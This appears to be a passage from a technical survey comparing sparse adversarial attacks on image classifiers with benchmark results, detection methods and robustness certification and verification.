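This scaling corrects the earlier linear example, in which minimising the ℓ1 norm changed three features when two were enough. The score had to rise by 5.5, and the features contributed at rates of 8, 3 and 3 but could rise by only 0.125, 1 and 1. Moving any feature to its limit adds 1 to the scaled sum, but this raises the score by only 1 for the first feature and by 3 for each of the others. Minimising the scaled sum therefore gives (0, 1, 0.83), which changes only the second and third features.

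The scaled norm still can't guarantee sparsity for a deep network. With k = 5, it allows an attack to change all 784 pixels of an MNIST image by 0.6% of their available range. For a linear function, such a perturbation can never beat the best one that changes only five pixels, but for a curved function it might.

### The eight formulations side by side

| Attack | Problem | Treatment of the count | Source of exact zeros | Unit counted | Magnitude cap |
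|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA | Minimum count, solved greedily | Adds two features at a time | Never changes unselected features | Entries | None |
| One-pixel | Budget, k = 1 (also 3 and 5) | Fixes it in advance | Changes only the listed pixels | Pixels | None |
| SparseFool | Minimum count | Replaces it with the ℓ1 norm | Linear solver stops once it reaches the boundary | Pixels | Optional |
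| Homotopy | Penalised | Keeps it and lowers λ in stages | Hard thresholding | Entries or groups | 0.05 |
| Non-Lipschitz (NLA) | Penalised | Replaces it with an ℓp penalty | Thresholding and support shrinking | Pixels | None in the basic model |
| GSE | Penalised, then a fixed region | Uses a half-power penalty with a weight for each pixel | Thresholding, then the fixed region | Pixels | None |
| σ-zero | Minimum count | Replaces it with a smooth count | Adaptive threshold | Entries | None |
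| Sparse-PGD | Budget | Learns a mask with at most k ones | The mask | Pixels | None |

To produce exact zeros, each of the eight attacks uses an operation besides gradient descent that either resets small changes to zero or prevents most positions from changing. The penalty and this operation are therefore separate choices. If a new attack changes both and alters fewer positions, that result does not show which change helped.

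### AttackBench: one query budget for every attack

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest direct comparison, testing 102 implementations of 20 attacks, with several norms, on five CIFAR-10 networks and four ImageNet networks. Every attack had at most 2,000 passes through the network per image, counting forward and backward passes separately. The benchmark records the best perturbation an attack finds, even if the attack itself returns a later, worse one. For attacks with a fixed perturbation budget, it searches for the smallest budget that works.

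The ranking uses a measure called optimality. For each image, the benchmark takes the smallest perturbation that any attack found as the reference. It then plots how accuracy falls as the allowed size grows, for the attack under test and for the reference. If ρ is the accuracy without an attack, ε₀ is the size at which the reference brings accuracy to zero, and A is the area under a curve up to ε₀, then

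optimality = (ρ·ε₀ − A for the attack)/(ρ·ε₀ − A for the reference)

Suppose a network classifies three images correctly. The reference changes 2, 4 and 6 entries, and an attack changes 3, 4 and 8. The curves end at 6, so the attack's 8 counts as 6. The areas under the curves are 4 for the reference and 4.33 for the attack, so the optimality is (6 − 4.33)/(6 − 4), or 83%. The score would be the same if the attack had failed on the third image.

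The next table gives the results for the ℓ0 count, averaged over the five CIFAR-10 networks.

| Attack | Optimality | Success rate | Running time relative to σ-zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ-zero | 98.4% | 100% | 1 |
| FMN | 85.3% | 98.7% | 0.95 |
| VFGA | 80.2% | 94.4% | 0.36 |
| PGD0 | 66.7% | 100% | 1.87 |
| PDPGD | 39.3% | 99.5% | 0.96 |

On ImageNet, σ-zero scored 99.8% and FMN again came second. VFGA scored 71.2%, PDPGD 53.6% and PGD0 39.2%.

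All five attacks ran under the same limit, so these results support σ-zero's lead over the other four. But the benchmark has only six implementations of ℓ0 attacks, covering these five methods, and σ-zero is the only one of the eight main attacks in the ℓ0 ranking. σ-zero's score of 98.4% means that it nearly always matched the best of the five attacks. The score does not estimate how far σ-zero's results are from the true minimum.

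The benchmark is also not fully independent. Cinà, Pintor and Biggio worked on both the benchmark and σ-zero, and Pintor led the work on FMN, which came second. The shared query limit and public code make favouritism less likely, but a comparison by another group is still needed.

An attack's rank depends on more than its basic algorithm. On CIFAR-10, PDPGD came last for the ℓ0 count but first for the ℓ1 norm, with 93.2%. Its primal-dual method evidently works, so its poor ℓ0 result is probably due to the ℓ0 version or its default settings.

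Implementations of the same attack can differ even more. The original code for ℓ1-APGD scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10, while another library's version scored about 26%. That version restarted the attack five times, which used up the query allowance before it could try smaller budgets. Switching implementations can therefore change the results more than papers claim a new penalty does.

Cinà, Rony and colleagues found that nearly all the leading attacks normalise the gradient or use a similar projection. None of the top-ranked attacks keeps a fixed step size.

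### SparseFool and Sparse-PGD under a pixel budget

Zhong and Liu compare Sparse-PGD with SparseFool and CornerSearch. The table shows each network's remaining accuracy on CIFAR-10 when each attack may change 20 pixels. For Sparse-PGD, it gives the result of whichever of the two versions does better on that network.

| Training | SparseFool | CornerSearch | Sparse-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 17.5% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
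| ℓ∞ | 49.4% | 32.6% | 9.9% |
| ℓ1 | 65.4% | 32.3% | 17.9% |
| ℓ0, sTRADES | 88.3% | 69.9% | 81.7% |

Sparse-PGD is much stronger than SparseFool on the first three networks. The comparison is somewhat unfair to SparseFool, which is not designed to stay within a pixel budget. Zhong and Liu note that its perturbations lose much of their strength when cut down to fit that budget.

On the network trained against Sparse-PGD, CornerSearch overtakes it, as Sparse-RS also does.

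σ-zero is missing from this comparison. It did better than Sparse-PGD in most of the fixed-budget tests by Cinà and colleagues, but those tests counted entries, so they do not establish the same order for pixels.

### Why NLA cannot be ranked through FMN

These rankings do not include the non-Lipschitz attack. Lin and colleagues published it in 2023, before σ-zero and Sparse-PGD appeared. The main tests of those two attacks omit it, as does AttackBench.

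NLA and σ-zero can't be compared through their results against FMN. NLA changes roughly 14% fewer pixels than FMN on average. On C1, the CIFAR-10 network trained against ℓ∞ perturbations, σ-zero changes a median of 11 entries, 58% fewer than FMN's 26. Setting FMN's count to 100 would give NLA 86 and σ-zero 42, but for several reasons this doesn't show that σ-zero needs about half as many changes as NLA.

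FMN is stronger on some networks than on others. σ-zero's lead over it ranges from about 15% on two sparse-trained CIFAR-10 networks, after retuning, to 62.5% on an MNIST network, so a percentage measured on one set of networks is a poor guide to the lead on another.

The counts also use different units. A perturbation with 11 entries could cover anywhere from 85% fewer to 22% more pixels than one with 26 entries, depending on how the entries share pixels.

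Greyscale images avoid this problem. On two MNIST networks trained against dense perturbations, Cinà and colleagues report that σ-zero changes a median of 16 and 9 pixels, compared with 29 and 24 for FMN. The unit therefore cannot explain all of σ-zero's advantage over FMN, but these results still don't compare σ-zero with NLA.

The average and the median can also give very different impressions of the same results. Suppose FMN changes 5, 20 and 125 pixels on three images and another attack changes 5, 8 and 125. The median falls by 60%, from 20 to 8, while the average falls by only 8%, from 50 to 46. An attack reported to lower the average by 14% could therefore lower the median by much more, or not at all.

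Finally, NLA's average covers both targeted and untargeted attacks, while the σ-zero figures are all untargeted. A fair test would run NLA and σ-zero on the same images and networks, with the same goal, unit for counting changes and number of gradient computations. Until someone does that, NLA's reported advantage over FMN does not establish whether it is better or worse than σ-zero.

### What a low count leaves out

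Finding a small set of changes can take a long time, and a faster attack may fail more often. In AttackBench, VFGA took about a third as long as σ-zero on CIFAR-10 because it needed an average of 388 forward and 18 backward passes, but on ImageNet it succeeded on 63.6% of images.

The count is also a poor measure of visibility. A single pixel turned from black to white is easy to see, whereas a change of 8/255 to every entry of a CIFAR-10 image is hard to see, even though the two perturbations have almost the same Euclidean length (1.73 for the single pixel).

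Perturbations with the fewest changes may also transfer poorly to other networks. A minimum-count attack removes changes until the image lies just beyond one network's decision boundary, and another network's boundary may be further away. Zhong and Liu report a high transfer success rate for Sparse-PGD, which uses a fixed budget and does not remove unnecessary changes. The attacks would need to be compared at equal numbers of changes to determine how much of that success comes from the larger budget.

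### Detecting an attack from its effects

A defender can look for unusual behaviour inside the network instead of counting changed pixels. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compares a batch of incoming images with a set of clean ones, using the features that the classifier computes just before its final layer. The test measures how much the two sets of features differ, then pools the images, divides them at random many times, and measures the difference for each division. It raises an alarm if the real difference is larger than 95% of the random ones. This limits false alarms to about 5% when both sets come from the same source.

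Earlier tests of this kind mainly compared the average features of the two sets and needed large batches. In one experiment by Zhou and colleagues, such a test detected 91% of batches with 100 adversarial images but only 59% of batches with 20.

USAD instead compares how widely the features are spread in the clean images and in the incoming ones. It calculates the spread of each set as 1 minus the average similarity between the features of pairs of images, where identical features have a similarity of 1. USAD also adds random noise to each image and checks whether its features change in an unusual way, which may happen when the image lies near a decision boundary.

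With batches of only ten images, USAD detected almost every attack at a perturbation size of 4/255, at least 24.8% better than earlier tests. That result is for small, dense changes, so it does not show how well USAD detects a few large ones. USAD does not use the number of changed pixels, so changing fewer would help an attacker only if it also made the features look more normal. Sparse attacks that stop as soon as they succeed may leave images close to the boundary, where the noise test should be most useful, but this needs to be tested.

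The alarm applies to a whole batch and does not identify the altered image. A new camera could also set it off without any attack, because the test detects any change in the distribution of images that affects these features.

### Lower bounds from a voting classifier

The best result across all attacks in AttackBench is only an upper bound on the minimum perturbation size. A lower bound requires a certificate, which is a proof that no perturbation smaller than that bound works.

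Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, obtain certificates by classifying many copies of an image, each with most of its pixels hidden at random, and choosing the class with the most votes. Changing a few pixels cannot affect the votes from copies in which all of those pixels are hidden.

Suppose each vote uses 40 random pixels of a 784-pixel image, and an attacker changes 8. The chance that a vote avoids all 8 is about 66%:

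(744/784) · (743/783) · … · (737/777) ≈ 0.66

At most 34% of the votes can therefore change. If one class had 90% of the votes before the attack, it still has at least 55% afterwards, so no choice of 8 pixels and colours can change the result. In practice, the defender estimates the vote shares from a finite sample and must allow for sampling error.

The median certificate was 8 pixels on MNIST and 16 on ImageNet. A similar method that used random noise instead of hiding pixels had medians of 4 and 1. Levine and Feizi also attacked their MNIST classifier and found that the median image withstood changes of up to 31 pixels. The true median number of pixel changes needed to fool this classifier is therefore between 9 and about 32. The gap could come from a loose certificate, a weak attack or both.

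On the voting classifier, the certificate covers 8 pixels while the attack needed 31, which is a considerable gap. The paper presents the certificate as tight because 8 pixels is close to what attacks need on ordinary MNIST classifiers, but the certificate does not apply to those models. The defence also reduced accuracy by around 2.3% and needs many classifications for every image.

### Exact verification of ordinary networks

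Other researchers certify an ordinary network, without changing how it classifies images, by proving many sets of pixels safe at once. If no change to a group of 30 pixels alters the network's classification, then no change to any five of those pixels alters it either. The verifier needs enough groups that every possible set of five pixels lies inside at least one of them.

Such a collection of groups is called a covering design. With seven pixels and a budget of two, for example, there are 21 pairs, but seven groups of three can cover them all:

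{1,2,3}, {1,4,5}, {1,6,7}, {2,4,6}, {2,5,7}, {3,4,7}, {3,5,6}

If the verifier cannot prove that a group is safe, it covers that group with smaller ones. Once a group is no larger than the pixel budget, it passes the group to an exact solver. Larger groups mean fewer proofs, but each proof is harder. CoVerD, from *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (2024) by Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues, chooses between coverings by predicting their group sizes. It then builds the chosen covering piece by piece to save memory.

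Allowing every pixel in a group to change at once makes the bound looser than necessary, because the attacker can change only a few of them. The convex hull that Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen describe removes much of this slack. Using it made the leading verifier 1.24 to 7.07 times as fast on its hardest benchmarks, with a geometric mean of 3.16.

Deng and colleagues tighten the bound further by requiring that some of the changed pixels come from a chosen set. Suppose a linear lower bound puts the correct class ahead by 4, and changing four pixels can reduce the lead by 2.5, 2, 1 and 0.5. If the attack may change two pixels, the worst pair reduces the lead by 4.5, so the bound is inconclusive. If at least one of the two must come from the last two pixels, the largest reduction is 2.5 + 1 = 3.5. This proves five of the six pairs safe at once, and the verifier needs to examine only the remaining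 pair, the first two pixels, more closely.

### How close attacks come to the minimum

Deng and colleagues ran σ-zero before starting their proofs, so their results give upper and lower bounds for the same networks. They tested every budget from three to six pixels on eleven small networks for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Adding up their results gives 1,058 cases in which a network classified an image correctly.

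| Budget | Successful perturbation known before verification | Proven robust | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 pixels | 118 | 940 | 0 |
| 4 pixels | 209 | 839 | 10 |
| 5 pixels | 318 | 641 | 99 |
| 6 pixels | 412 | 367 | 279 |

With a budget of three pixels, the verifier proved that no perturbation existed whenever the initial search found none. With four pixels, the search missed a perturbation in at most 10 cases. This is much stronger evidence for σ-zero than its lead over other attacks, because the comparison is with the true minimum.

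The gap widens as the budget grows. With five pixels, between 61% and 70% of the correctly classified images are robust, and with six pixels, between 35% and 61% are. The table does not show whether the attack or the verifier is responsible for the remaining cases. Many of them are probably due to the 30-minute limit on each proof, since a 784-pixel image has about 130 times as many sets of six pixels as sets of five.

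Even so, verification has improved quickly. CoVerD completed 100 of the 740 proofs attempted with a budget of five pixels, while the verifier by Deng and colleagues completed 641.

The networks are much smaller than those in most attack comparisons. The eleven in the table have between 384 and 4,504 neurons, and five of them were trained to withstand sparse changes, which makes the proofs easier. Colour images are also harder to verify, because three pixels contain nine entries. On one small CIFAR-10 network, the verifier proved robustness to three changed pixels for four of five images. σ-zero's near-perfect results on small greyscale problems therefore do not show that it gets as close to the minimum on a large ImageNet network.
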